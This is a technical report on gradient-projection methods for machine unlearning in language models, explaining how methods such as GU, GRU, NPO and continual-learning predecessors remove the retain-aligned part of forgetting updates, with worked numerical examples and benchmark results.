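# Gradient projection in machine unlearning: removing the retain-aligned part of a forgetting update, and whether this protects retained knowledge

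## Unlearning and why a forgetting step damages other knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it loses chosen training data, or the knowledge it learned from that data, and keeps the rest. The early motive was privacy law. Under the "right to be forgotten", a person can require an organisation to delete their data, but a model trained on that data may still reproduce it. Developers of large language models (systems that write text by predicting one word-piece, or token, after another) also want to remove copyrighted passages and knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Gradient projection is one family of unlearning methods. It computes the change to the model that would produce forgetting, removes the part that would disturb what the model should keep, and applies the remainder.

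The *forget set* is the data the model should unlearn, and the *retain set* is the data on which its behaviour should stay the same. In principle the retain set is all the other training data, but in practice it is often a small sample of them. The usual goal is a model that behaves as if it had been retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define unlearning this way in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes too much compute, so unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, set a different goal of full removal, which means making performance on the forget set as poor as possible, whatever a retrained model would have scored.

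### Benchmarks and their measures

Most experiments on language models use one or more of three benchmarks. The most common is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed. Maini, Feng and colleagues built it for *TOFU* (2024) by having the language model GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Because these authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this material. The experimenter trains a model on all 200 authors and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). The other authors form the retain set.

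TOFU's *model utility* summarises how well a model keeps its other knowledge after unlearning. It combines the probability of the true answer, the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the true one (ROUGE), and a "truth ratio" that compares the probability of false answers with that of a paraphrased true one. Maini and colleagues take these three scores on the retained authors, on real authors and on general world facts, and report the harmonic mean of the nine numbers, so one score near zero pulls the result close to zero. *Forget quality* is the p-value of a statistical test that compares truth ratios from the unlearned model with those from a retrained one. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, although failing to detect a difference between two models is weaker evidence than showing that they are alike.

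More recent work often reports *extraction strength*, which measures how easily a model can reconstruct the target text from constrained prompts. After unlearning, it should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all of TOFU scored 0.71 on the 10% forget set and 0.65 on the retain set, while the same model without that training scored about 0.06 and 0.07.

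MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text, with separate forget sets of news articles and books. It tests whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it still answers questions about them, and whether an outsider could detect that the forget set was in the training data. *MUSE* (2024) instructed GPT-4 to write each question from an excerpt and copy a short answer verbatim from it. The detection test gives a privacy-leakage score that is ideally zero, and deviations in either direction count against a method. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model retrained without the news forget set still scored 33.3 out of 100 on questions about it, against 62.9 for the original model. A method that scores zero on these questions has therefore removed more than retraining would.

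WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model with no relevant knowledge should score about 25% by guessing. A difference between two scores close to 25% is therefore poor evidence that one method removed more knowledge than the other. Experimenters pair WMDP with MMLU, a general test of four-option questions across 57 academic and professional subjects, to check whether the model retains other knowledge. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one unlearning method lowered a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44.5% to 24.6%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.5% to 25.5%, leaving both close to the score expected from guessing.

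### How a method makes a model forget

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which number in the billions. A *loss* measures how badly the model does on some data; for language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The *gradient* of a loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter, and so points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent trains a model by taking many small steps against the gradient to lower the loss. The simplest form of unlearning is gradient ascent on the forget set, which takes steps along the gradient to raise the loss, in the hope of reversing training.

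Most methods fit one template, which Fan and colleagues write as the minimisation of

L_f(θ) + λ L_r(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters. The forget loss L_f is whatever the method lowers in order to forget, the retain loss L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the second against the first. The gradients of the two losses, g_f and g_r, are the *forget gradient* and the *retain gradient*.

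The template becomes gradient ascent when L_f is the negated training loss and λ = 0. Adding the retain loss, usually with λ = 1, gives *gradient difference*. Both methods are flawed because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering L_f indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues found that under gradient ascent alone, model utility soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

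Their remedy, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), replaces the forget loss with the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, p₀ is the probability that the model gave it before unlearning, and β is a positive constant. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). The weight equals 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely, so the pressure fades on whatever the model has already lost. For a simple logistic classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO.

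*SimNPO*, from Fan and colleagues, drops the comparison with the old model and replaces (p/p₀)^β with p^(β/n), where n is the length of the answer in tokens. They criticize NPO for pushing an answer's probability down from its value under the old model, even when that value was already low. These losses are still in use. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) applies gradient difference and NPO to language-model agents, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that practical methods typically add a retain term to NPO or SimNPO.

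### What one forgetting step does to the retain loss

Suppose an update moves the parameters by a small step d. To a first approximation,

change in L_r ≈ g_r · d

where the dot is the inner product: multiply each parameter's slope by the distance that parameter moves, and add up the results. This linear estimate is the basis of every projection method. It ignores curvature, which adds a second-order term that matters more as steps grow.

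Plain gradient descent on the forget loss takes the step d = −η g_f, where η is the learning rate. In gradient ascent, g_f = −h, where h is the ordinary training gradient on the forget set. The step is therefore +ηh, and it changes the retain loss by about η g_r · h, where g_r is the gradient of the retain loss. This change has the same sign as the *coupling*, the cosine of the angle between g_r and h. When the coupling is positive, raising the training loss on the forget set tends to raise the retain loss too.

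In a model with two parameters, let the forget-loss gradient be h = (2, 1), the retain-loss gradient be g_r = (1, 2), and the step size be η = 0.01. The ascent step ηh = (0.02, 0.01) raises the training loss on the forget set by about 0.05, as intended, but it also raises the retain loss by about 0.04. The coupling is 0.8. If the forget loss depended only on the first parameter and the retain loss only on the second, the inner product of the gradients would be zero and the step would not change the retain loss.

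In a real network, the same weights handle grammar, the form of a biographical answer and the facts about many people, so a step that makes one author's birthplace less probable also moves weights that produce the birthplaces of others. Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model unlearn 5% of TOFU, and at each step they measured the inner product of the forget gradient with the gradients on the forgotten and the retained data. The value for the forgotten data fell from about zero to −350,000. The value for the retained data was similar in scale and trend, so the damage was about as large as the forgetting. They attributed much of the damage to gradient ascent itself. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so the tokens the model has already forgotten get the largest weight, and even a slight overlap with retained knowledge becomes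 a large one.

The damage also depends on how similar the retained knowledge is to what the model is losing. When Maini and colleagues applied gradient difference to the same 5% task, answers about the retained fictitious authors got much worse, answers about real authors less so, and answers about world facts hardly at all. We would expect this order if similar data have similar gradients, though the experiment did not measure gradients.

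Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, found that the cosine similarity between the gradients on retained and unlearning data dropped sharply in their TOFU runs while the retain loss rose, under both NPO and gradient ascent. The damage probably caused some of that drop, because once forgetting has raised the retain loss, the descent direction for that loss tends to point the model back toward its earlier weights.

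### Repairing damage or preventing it

A retain term in the objective does not change the forgetting part of the step. With d = −η(g_f + λ g_r), the linear estimate becomes

change in L_r ≈ −η g_r · g_f − ηλ ‖g_r‖²

where ‖g_r‖ is the length of the retain gradient. The first term is the same interference as before, and it raises the retain loss whenever g_r and g_f point in opposing directions. The second always lowers the retain loss, but it grows with the square of the retain gradient, and a model fresh from training on the retain data has a small one. So the repair is feeble at first and gains strength only after damage has made the retain gradient large. Maini and colleagues saw runs that look like this: under gradient difference, model utility first dropped drastically and then crept back up, while forget quality decayed.

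Adding a retain term to the forgetting loss reduces the damage to other knowledge but doesn't prevent it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments on 5% of TOFU, gradient ascent reduced the ROUGE score on the retained authors from 0.98 to zero. Gradient difference, which adds a retain term, reduced it to 0.42, and NPO and SimNPO, also with a retain term, reduced it to 0.47 and 0.54. Model utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.56 under gradient difference, because it is a harmonic mean that depends heavily on the scores for real authors and world facts, which were low to begin with. A good utility score can therefore hide considerable damage to the retained knowledge most similar to the forget set.

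Up to a point, a heavier retain term can improve forgetting as well as retention. Zhang and colleagues varied its weight from 0 to 5 alongside NPO on the 10% task. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose until the weight reached 2 and then declined. They guess that the retain term preserves the general shape of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it, which is roughly how a retrained model behaves.

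Before the model takes a forgetting step, projection removes the part of the update that lies along the retain gradients, so that g_r · d = 0 and the linear estimate of the damage is zero. Such a step is *first-order neutral*. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) argues for projection because the mixed objective amounts to forgetting and retraining at once, which is hard to stabilise and relies heavily on a retain set that may be small. The paper's method still adds back a share of the average retain gradient after projecting, and the paper reports that this helps considerably.

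### Two opposite uses of "tangent"

Projection papers use the word "tangent" in contradictory senses. Zhou and colleagues call the span of the retain gradients (all the directions one can build by adding and scaling them) the "retain tangent subspace". Movement within that span changes the retain loss, so their method discards the "tangential" component of the forget gradient and keeps the "normal" one.

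Shamsian and colleagues start from the set of all parameter values at which every retained example keeps its current loss. Under mild conditions this set is a smooth surface. A gradient is perpendicular to the surface on which its loss is constant, so the tangent space consists of the directions orthogonal to all the retain gradients. Their method keeps only the part of the forgetting update that lies in this tangent space.

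The two papers describe the same operation, except that they measure angles differently. Zhou and colleagues call the part they remove tangential, while Shamsian and colleagues describe it as the part that leaves the tangent space. The rest of this report calls it the *retain-aligned component*, meaning the part of a forgetting update that lies in the span of the retain gradients that a method protects.

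## The projection step and what it guarantees

A forgetting step is d = ηu, where η is the step size and u = −g_f is the direction. In gradient ascent u = h, so the coupling is the cosine between u and g_r. Projection makes the smallest change to u that brings the estimated change in the retain loss, η g_r · u, to zero.

### Removing one retain gradient

Split u into a part along g_r and a remainder. The part along g_r equals c g_r for some number c, and the remainder is perpendicular to g_r when

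g_r · (u − c g_r) = 0

Solving for c gives (u · g_r) / ‖g_r‖², so the projected direction is

u⊥ = u − (u · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

The choice of c makes g_r · u⊥ = 0, which proves that the projected step is first-order neutral at any step size.

Suppose u = (3, 4), g_r = (0, 2) and η = 0.1. The inner product is 8 and the lengths are 5 and 2, so the cosine is 0.8. The projection coefficient is c = 8/4 = 2, which gives u⊥ = (3, 4) − 2 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). To first order, the original step raises the retain loss by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and the projected step leaves it unchanged. The forget loss has gradient −u, so the original step lowers it by about 0.1 × 25 = 2.5, but the projected step lowers it by only about 0.1 × 9 = 0.9.

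u⊥ depends on the direction of the retain gradient g_r but not on its size. A near-zero gradient that is mostly sampling noise therefore removes as much from the step as a large, well-measured gradient pointing the same way. If the gradient is exactly zero, every step is first-order neutral and there is nothing to remove.

GU, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, builds its protected directions from a retain loss that is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. If the reference is the model before unlearning, the divergence starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero. The projection then doesn't protect the first step, and the protected directions appear only after the model has begun to drift from the reference.

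### Several retain gradients

With more than one retain gradient, removing the part of the update along each one in turn generally doesn't leave a result perpendicular to all of them. Suppose the retain gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the update is u = (1, 2, 3). Removing the part along (1, 0, 0) leaves (0, 2, 3). Removing the part of that vector along (1, 1, 0) leaves (−1, 1, 3), which is no longer perpendicular to (1, 0, 0).

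The remedy is to replace the retain gradients with an orthonormal basis: vectors q₁, …, q_k of length one, perpendicular to each other, that span the same retain-gradient subspace. The Gram–Schmidt procedure builds them in order, subtracting from each new gradient its components along the vectors already in the basis and scaling what is left to length one. Then

u⊥ = u − Σ (u · q_i) q_i

In the example, the basis is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and u⊥ = (0, 0, 3). For a model with p parameters, the subtraction takes on the order of kp operations, so the projection itself needs little compute when k is small.

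Since u⊥ is orthogonal to every q_i, it is orthogonal to every linear combination of them, including each retain gradient and the average of those gradients. Zhou and colleagues prove that a step leaves the summed loss of every finite selection of retained examples unchanged to first order if and only if it is orthogonal to the span of all the retained examples' gradients. Orthogonality is sufficient because the gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients. It is necessary because the condition must also hold for each example on its own.

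Protecting only the average retain loss is a weaker guarantee than protecting the loss on each example. Suppose the retain set in the two-parameter example has two examples, with gradients (1, 2) and (−1, 2). Their average is (0, 2), the g_r used above. The projected step 0.1 × (3, 0) leaves the average loss unchanged, but it raises the loss on one example by 0.3 and lowers it on the other by 0.3. To protect both, the step would have to be orthogonal to both gradients, and because they span the plane, only a zero step would satisfy this.

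The guarantee also covers only the projected parameters. To save memory, GU projects only the updates to the last few transformer blocks (the repeated layers of a language model), the final normalisation and the output head. If earlier layers are also updated, those updates affect the retain loss as they would without projection. GU keeps a separate basis for each tensor (array of weights). Making each tensor's contribution to the damage zero is enough to make the total zero, but it is stricter than necessary, because an increase in retain loss from one tensor could be offset by a decrease from another.

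### The fastest neutral step

Many steps are neutral, including the zero step. The projected step is chosen because it lowers the forget loss fastest among neutral steps of the same length. Zhou and colleagues prove this in Lemma 3.2. They measure lengths and angles in a metric taken from the optimizer, but the same argument works with the ordinary inner product.

Write g_f = g_∥ + g_⊥, where g_∥ lies in the retain-gradient subspace and g_⊥ is perpendicular to it. Let d be any neutral step of length one. Because d is perpendicular to g_∥,

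g_f · d = g_⊥ · d ≥ −‖g_⊥‖

The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths in size. Equality holds only when d points exactly opposite to g_⊥, which is the direction of u⊥ because u = −g_f. The step of length one along u⊥ therefore reduces the linear estimate of the forget loss more than any other neutral step of that length. It is also the best such step for the combined objective L_f + αL_r, whatever the weight α, because the retain term contributes nothing to the linear estimate along a neutral direction.

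"Fastest" here means the fastest decrease in the forget loss over a single small step. If the forget loss is a poor measure of what the model still knows, projection does not correct this. For example, gradient ascent's loss has no lower bound, and projection does not add one.

The result also depends on the constraint. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues present the GU update as the best step that leaves the total retain loss unchanged. Strictly, that constraint requires removing only the part of the update along the average retain gradient. Removing the part in the span of all the individual retain gradients solves a stricter problem, in which no retain example's loss may change, and generally achieves less forgetting.

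### The price in forgetting

Let φ be the angle between u and the retain-gradient subspace. With one retain gradient and a positive coupling, cos φ is the coupling. Projection shortens the direction from ‖u‖ to ‖u‖ sin φ, and the linear forget gain falls from η‖u‖² to

η u · u⊥ = η‖u‖² sin² φ

Projection multiplies the gain by sin φ twice, once because the step is shorter and once because it is at an angle to u. Rescaling the step to its original length removes the first factor. In the example, sin φ = 0.6, so the gain falls from 2.5 to 0.9 without rescaling and to 1.5 with it.

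| Cosine between u and the protected subspace | Forget gain left, no rescaling | Forget gain left, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.80 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

Projection therefore reduces forgetting only slightly when the forget and retain gradients overlap little, but then there was also little damage to prevent. The reduction is larger when they overlap strongly, which is the case that motivates projection. In the example, recovering the full gain of 2.5 would take a step size of 0.28 instead of 0.1, and the step would be 1.67 times as long as the unprojected one. The linear estimate of its damage would still be zero, but that estimate becomes less accurate as steps lengthen.

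Protecting more directions never makes forgetting cheaper. In terms of the basis,

sin² φ = 1 − Σ (u · q_i)² / ‖u‖²

and each additional vector subtracts something or nothing. Wang and colleagues draw a practical conclusion for their own projection method, GRU (Gradient Rectified Unlearning): the choice of the underlying forgetting method matters, because the adjusted gradient keeps a substantial length only if the original one was not too opposed to retention.

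If the forget gradient lies wholly in the protected subspace, then u⊥ = 0 and the method takes no step. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a real local trade-off, not a defect of the projection. The proof above supports them, because when g_⊥ = 0, no neutral step changes the forget loss to first order. But the trade-off depends on which subspace the experimenter chose to protect. With the two retained examples above, protecting both stopped forgetting altogether, while protecting only their average left 36% of the gain.

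Rescaling needs more care in practice when almost all of the forgetting update is retain-aligned. At a cosine of 0.999, it multiplies what remains of the step after projection by about 22. If that remainder is mostly sampling or rounding error, the method takes a full-length step in a nearly random direction.

Zhou and colleagues argue that projection rarely stops forgetting in practice. Across 72 TOFU configurations, adding GU worsened extraction strength on the forget set in 21 and improved it in 38. These results compare models at the end of full runs, during which the projected and unprojected models follow different paths, so they don't contradict the claim that projection reduces how much each step contributes to forgetting.

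### Projecting only on conflict

If u · g_r is negative, the forgetting step already lowers the retain loss. Full projection would remove that benefit and some of the forgetting. For example, with u = (3, −4), the same g_r = (0, 2) and η = 0.1, the unprojected step lowers the forget loss by 2.5 and the retain loss by 0.8. The projected step lowers the forget loss by 0.9 and leaves the retain loss unchanged.

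GRU therefore projects only when the two goals conflict. Wang and colleagues look for the adjusted forget gradient g̃ that is closest to g_f, subject to g̃ · g_r ≥ 0. This condition means that a descent step along g̃ does not raise the retain loss, to first order. The allowed gradients fill the half of the space on one side of a flat boundary. If g_f is already on the allowed side, the closest point is g_f itself. Otherwise it is the perpendicular projection of g_f onto the boundary. One formula covers both:

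g̃ = g_f + (max(−g_f · g_r, 0) / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

When there is a conflict, this is the ordinary projection. A small extension of the earlier proof shows that the projected step gives the fastest forgetting of any step of the same length that does not raise the retain loss.

On the linear estimate, then, projecting only on conflict is at least as good as projecting always, for both losses. The case for projecting always has to rest on something the estimate leaves out. A step that lowers the loss on a small retain sample may be fitting that sample, which isn't the same as preserving what the model knew. The conflict test also depends on the sign of one inner product, and when the gradients are nearly perpendicular a different batch can reverse it. GRU reduces this noise by using a running average of retain gradients,

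ḡ_t = (1 − γ) ḡ_{t−1} + γ g_t

where g_t is the retain gradient on the current batch and a smaller γ gives older batches more weight. The price is that the average mixes in gradients from earlier versions of the model, so the constraint holds exactly for ḡ_t and only approximately for the current retain gradient.

With several retain gradients, the one-sided version no longer has a simple formula, because removing a conflict with one gradient can create a conflict with another. Finding the closest allowed step then means solving a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that requires a solver.

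### Putting the retain term back

Many forgetting objectives already contain a retain term, which projection can remove. Suppose GRU receives the combined gradient g_f + λg_r from gradient difference. If this gradient conflicts with g_r, projection removes λg_r completely because it lies exactly along g_r, and the result is the same as if λ had been zero. The retain term still affects whether GRU projects, since a large enough λ prevents the conflict.

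GU separates the two. It recovers the forget gradient by subtracting the retain gradient from the combined one, projects only the forget part, and adds the retain part afterwards. Ignoring its sign-aware rule, which comes below, the step is

d = −ρ (g_⊥ + β g_r)

with step size ρ and repair weight β ≥ 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that its first-order effect on the retain loss is −ρβ‖g_r‖², which is never positive. Repair no longer has to compete with first-order damage from the forgetting part, as it does in gradient difference.

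Projection keeps the forgetting part of the step from harming the retain loss, but the repair part still undoes forgetting. The same step changes the forget loss by −ρ(‖g_⊥‖² + β g_f · g_r), where the last product is negative when the goals conflict. In the running example, the change is −0.1 × (9 − 8β). At β = 1 the forget loss falls by only 0.1, and above β = 1.125 it rises.

Projection can also protect forgetting from the retain update. PCGrad, which Wang and colleagues name as a predecessor of GRU, comes from multi-task learning, where one model learns several tasks at once. When two tasks' gradients conflict, PCGrad projects each one to reduce the conflict. With forgetting and retention as the two tasks, it removes from each gradient the component along the other, then updates the model using the sum of the results. Both losses then fall to first order, unless the two gradients are exactly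 opposed, in which case the sum is zero and the model does not change.

Projecting only the retain gradient would give forgetting full priority. The retain update could not slow forgetting, but the forgetting update would still damage retained knowledge as before. A method might use this projection after the main forgetting is over. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain–Forget Entanglement* (Cheng et al., 2026) uses two phases of this kind. The first raises the forget loss while preserving accuracy on less related retained samples. The second uses a gradient projection step, regularised by a measure of distance between distributions, to reduce the damage to closely related samples, and aims to leave the forgetting intact.

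Applied to u = (3, 4), g_r = (0, 2) and a step size of 0.1, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Direction of the step | Fall in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (3, 4) | 2.5 | +0.8 |
| Gradient difference, λ = 1 | (3, 2) | 1.7 | +0.4 |
| Projection (always, or GRU) | (3, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Projection, rescaled | (5, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Projection plus repair, β = 1 | (3, −2) | 0.1 | −0.4 |
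| PCGrad | (3.96, −0.72) | 0.9 | −0.14 |
| Projecting only the retain gradient | (3.96, 3.28) | 2.5 | +0.66 |

PCGrad appears to do better than plain projection here, producing the same forgetting with a lower retain loss, but its step is about a third longer. With steps of equal length, plain projection produces more forgetting.

### Sign rules for single weights

The conflict test can also run weight by weight. If the product of a weight's movement u_j and its retain slope g_{r,j} is positive, moving that weight raises the retain loss, so the test sets its movement to zero. It leaves all other movements unchanged. Each weight then contributes zero or less to the linear estimate of the change in retain loss, so the total is also zero or less.

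The sign rule is stricter than GRU, which allows a harmful movement in one weight if movements in other weights offset it. For example, with u = (2, 1) and g_r = (1, 2), both per-weight products are positive, so the sign rule blocks the entire step. Projection gives (1.2, −0.6), which is neutral and keeps 36% of the forget gain. It does so by reversing the movement of the second weight, which the sign rule cannot do because it only keeps or deletes movements.

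The rule still loses forget gain when the two gradients are unrelated. If the signs of u_j and g_{r,j} agree about as often as they differ, it deletes about half the movements and, on average, half the forget gain. Projection loses almost none in this case, because the inner product is close to zero.

Multiplying each weight's movement by a different positive number doesn't change any of the signs, so a step that follows a sign rule still does not raise the linear estimate of the retain loss. The same rescaling can break orthogonality, which matters because optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately.

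### The sign error in GU's sign-aware rule

GU includes a rule for keeping part of what projection would remove. Zhou and colleagues argue that some components of the forget gradient inside the protected subspace lower the retain loss and so are worth keeping. The idea is sound, and GRU rests on the same reasoning. For each basis vector they compute

a_i = g_f · q_i and b_i = g_r · q_i

and keep the component a_i q_i if a_i b_i < −τ, where τ ≥ 0 is a threshold. They also cap the combined length of the kept components at κ‖g_⊥‖, with κ at most 1.

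As printed, the test selects the components that increase the retain loss. An optimizer subtracts the gradient, so keeping a_i q_i moves the parameters by −ρ a_i q_i and changes the retain loss by −ρ a_i b_i, which is positive when a_i b_i is negative. Zhou and colleagues write the total change as −ρ Σ a_i b_i and state that it is at most zero, but it is positive when every product in the sum is negative.

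In the running example, g_f = (−3, −4) and the single basis vector is (0, 1), so a = −4, b = 2 and their product is −8. With τ below 8, the rule keeps this component, which projection removed because it caused all the damage. With κ = 1, the cap shortens the component from 4 to 3, and the retain loss rises by 0.6, compared with 0.8 without any projection. A retain term of weight 1 would reduce this rise by 0.4, leaving a net rise of 0.2.

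The test would be correct if g_f were the direction of movement, as u is here. GU's algorithm rules this out because it adds the forget and retain losses, takes the gradient of the total, and passes the adjusted gradient to an optimizer that descends. Under this convention, the condition should be a_i b_i > τ. With one basis vector along g_r, a threshold of zero and no cap, the corrected rule is the same as GRU's.

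In a remark in their proofs, Zhou and colleagues warn that a sign-aware gate "may forfeit the retain monotonicity" of their main result, and say that anyone who uses one must explicitly state its effect on the retain loss. In the appendix that introduces the rule, they claim instead that it strengthens the result, but the remark is correct for the rule as printed.

Even with the sign corrected, the products a_i b_i depend on which basis describes the protected subspace, so the rule can keep different components under two equally valid bases. Full projection does not have this weakness, because the projected direction depends only on the subspace itself.

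The mistake does not affect Lemma 3.2 or the neutrality of plain projection, since neither uses the sign-aware rule. But if GU's experiments used the rule as printed, their steps included components that raise the retain loss, so first-order neutrality alone cannot explain the scores. The cap would limit these components, and the retain term would partly offset them.

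## Origins in continual learning: protecting gradients and protecting layer inputs

Gradient projection came to unlearning from continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks, usually without access to data from earlier ones. Training on a new task changes weights that the old tasks rely on, which can cause catastrophic forgetting, a collapse in accuracy on the old tasks. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) trained a small network on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After ordinary training with five passes over each task's data, average accuracy was 43%, and accuracy on a task had fallen by an average of 40 percentage points since the network learned it. Training on all the tasks shuffled together gave 89%.

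Some continual-learning methods compare each new gradient with the gradients of old data. Others block weight changes that would alter a layer's response to the inputs it receives from old data. Unlearning methods adopted both ideas, with the retain set in place of the old tasks and the forget gradient in place of the new task's gradient.

### Constraints on the new gradient

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, GEM (Gradient Episodic Memory), stores a few examples from each old task. At every step it computes the gradient g of the new task's loss and a gradient g_k for each old task k. It then applies the one-sided constraint that GRU uses in unlearning, once for each old task, and finds the vector g̃ closest to g that satisfies

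g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every old task k

The solution has the form

g̃ = g + Σ v_k g_k, with every v_k ≥ 0

where v_k is positive only if the step would otherwise harm task k. (The paper prints the matrix of old gradients with a minus sign, which would reverse the constraint.) Finding g̃ directly means solving for one unknown per parameter, about 1.1 million in their image-recognition network. The equivalent dual problem has one unknown v_k per old task, so at most 19 in their experiments.

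On the rotated digits, GEM also reached 89% after five passes, and accuracy on old tasks fell by only 2 points. With a single pass it reached 86%, and accuracy on old tasks rose by 5 points. That rise is possible because the inequality only prevents an old loss from increasing. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, storing more old examples raised GEM's average accuracy from 49% with 200 examples to 65% with 5,120.

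GEM is slow because it needs a gradient for every old task at every step. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) introduced A-GEM (Averaged GEM), which draws one random batch from all the stored examples and uses its gradient, g_ref, in a single constraint. If g · g_ref is negative, A-GEM removes the part of g that lies along g_ref. Otherwise it leaves g unchanged. GRU follows the same rule, with the forget gradient in place of g. Chaudhry and colleagues say that GEM better protects the worst-affected task, while A-GEM has better average accuracy, because GEM may block a step that harms one old task even when the step would lower the average old loss. An unlearning method that protects only the average retain loss likewise gives less protection to the worst-affected retained knowledge.

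### Output gradients instead of loss gradients

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which stores gradients from old tasks and discards the data. At the end of each task, OGD computes gradients on a sample of examples and turns them into an orthogonal basis with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It then removes the part of every later gradient that lies in the span of the stored gradients, whether or not the old and new tasks conflict.

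OGD stores gradients of the model's outputs, and not of its loss. A classifier produces one score, or *logit*, f_j for each class and converts the scores into probabilities a_j. For an example whose correct label is y (y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), the chain rule gives

∇L = Σ_j (a_j − y_j) ∇f_j

Once the model fits the example well, every factor a_j − y_j is close to zero, so the loss gradient nearly vanishes, although the output gradients ∇f_j need not shrink. Farajtabar and colleagues argue that loss gradients then carry little information about what the model must preserve.

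How much this matters depends on what a method does with the gradients. In an average such as g_ref, well-fitted examples contribute almost nothing. With two classes and one logit, an example that the model gets right with probability 0.999 has a hundredth of the weight of one at 0.9. Rescaling each example's gradient to length one removes this imbalance, and with a single logit, the loss gradient and the logit gradient then span the same line. With many classes they still differ, because the loss gradient is a mixture of the logit gradients, weighted by the model's current errors, and a step perpendicular to it can still change individual logits. Protecting every logit takes as many directions per example as there are classes. Farajtabar and colleagues protected only the logit of the correct class, which worked slightly better in their tests than the alternatives.

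The distinction also applies to unlearning because the model usually already fits its retained data well when unlearning begins. Near a good fit, output gradients also largely determine the curvature of the retain loss, so protecting them limits second-order damage as well as first-order damage.

OGD computes its gradients at the end of the old task and assumes that they stay roughly valid as the weights change. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD is robust to forgetting in an idealised setting that describes very wide networks. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates degrade OGD in ordinary networks. They also trained a network on five digit-image tasks in sequence, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Accuracy on the first task ended at 61% with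 ordinary training, 80% with OGD and 86% with A-GEM, compared with 93% for a network trained on all the tasks together. On the four later tasks, OGD and A-GEM were within two points of each other. A-GEM may have done better on the first task because it recomputes its old gradient at the current weights, whereas OGD's gradients for that task were four tasks old by the end.

### Gradient surgery for tasks learned together

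*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad to speed up multi-task learning, where there is no old task to protect. Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients is not harmful in itself, since averaging the gradients still lowers the combined loss. Conflict becomes harmful when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the linear estimate overstates the gain on its task and understates the loss on the other. PCGrad's projection removes the conflict, which is one of these three conditions. Yu and colleagues report an absolute improvement of more than 30% in multi-task reinforcement learning.

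For two tasks with convex losses, PCGrad provably converges either to the optimum or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad's convergence is hard to analyse in general because the method has no clear objective at each step, and that with more than two tasks it depends on projecting in a random order.

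Yu and colleagues expect sampling noise to keep the gradients of two useful tasks from being exactly opposed. In unlearning, however, the forgetting and retention gradients can be nearly opposite by design if the forget set closely resembles the retained data. PCGrad also treats its tasks as equals, so it gives no reason to put retention before forgetting, a priority that comes from continual learning.

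### Keeping a layer's outputs fixed

Protecting a layer's inputs gives a guarantee that doesn't rest on a linear estimate of the loss. A linear layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W. If the weights change by ΔW, the new output is

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

If ΔWx = 0 for every retained input x, the layer's outputs on those inputs stay exactly the same. This holds at any step size, and it holds over any number of steps because a sum of such changes also satisfies the condition.

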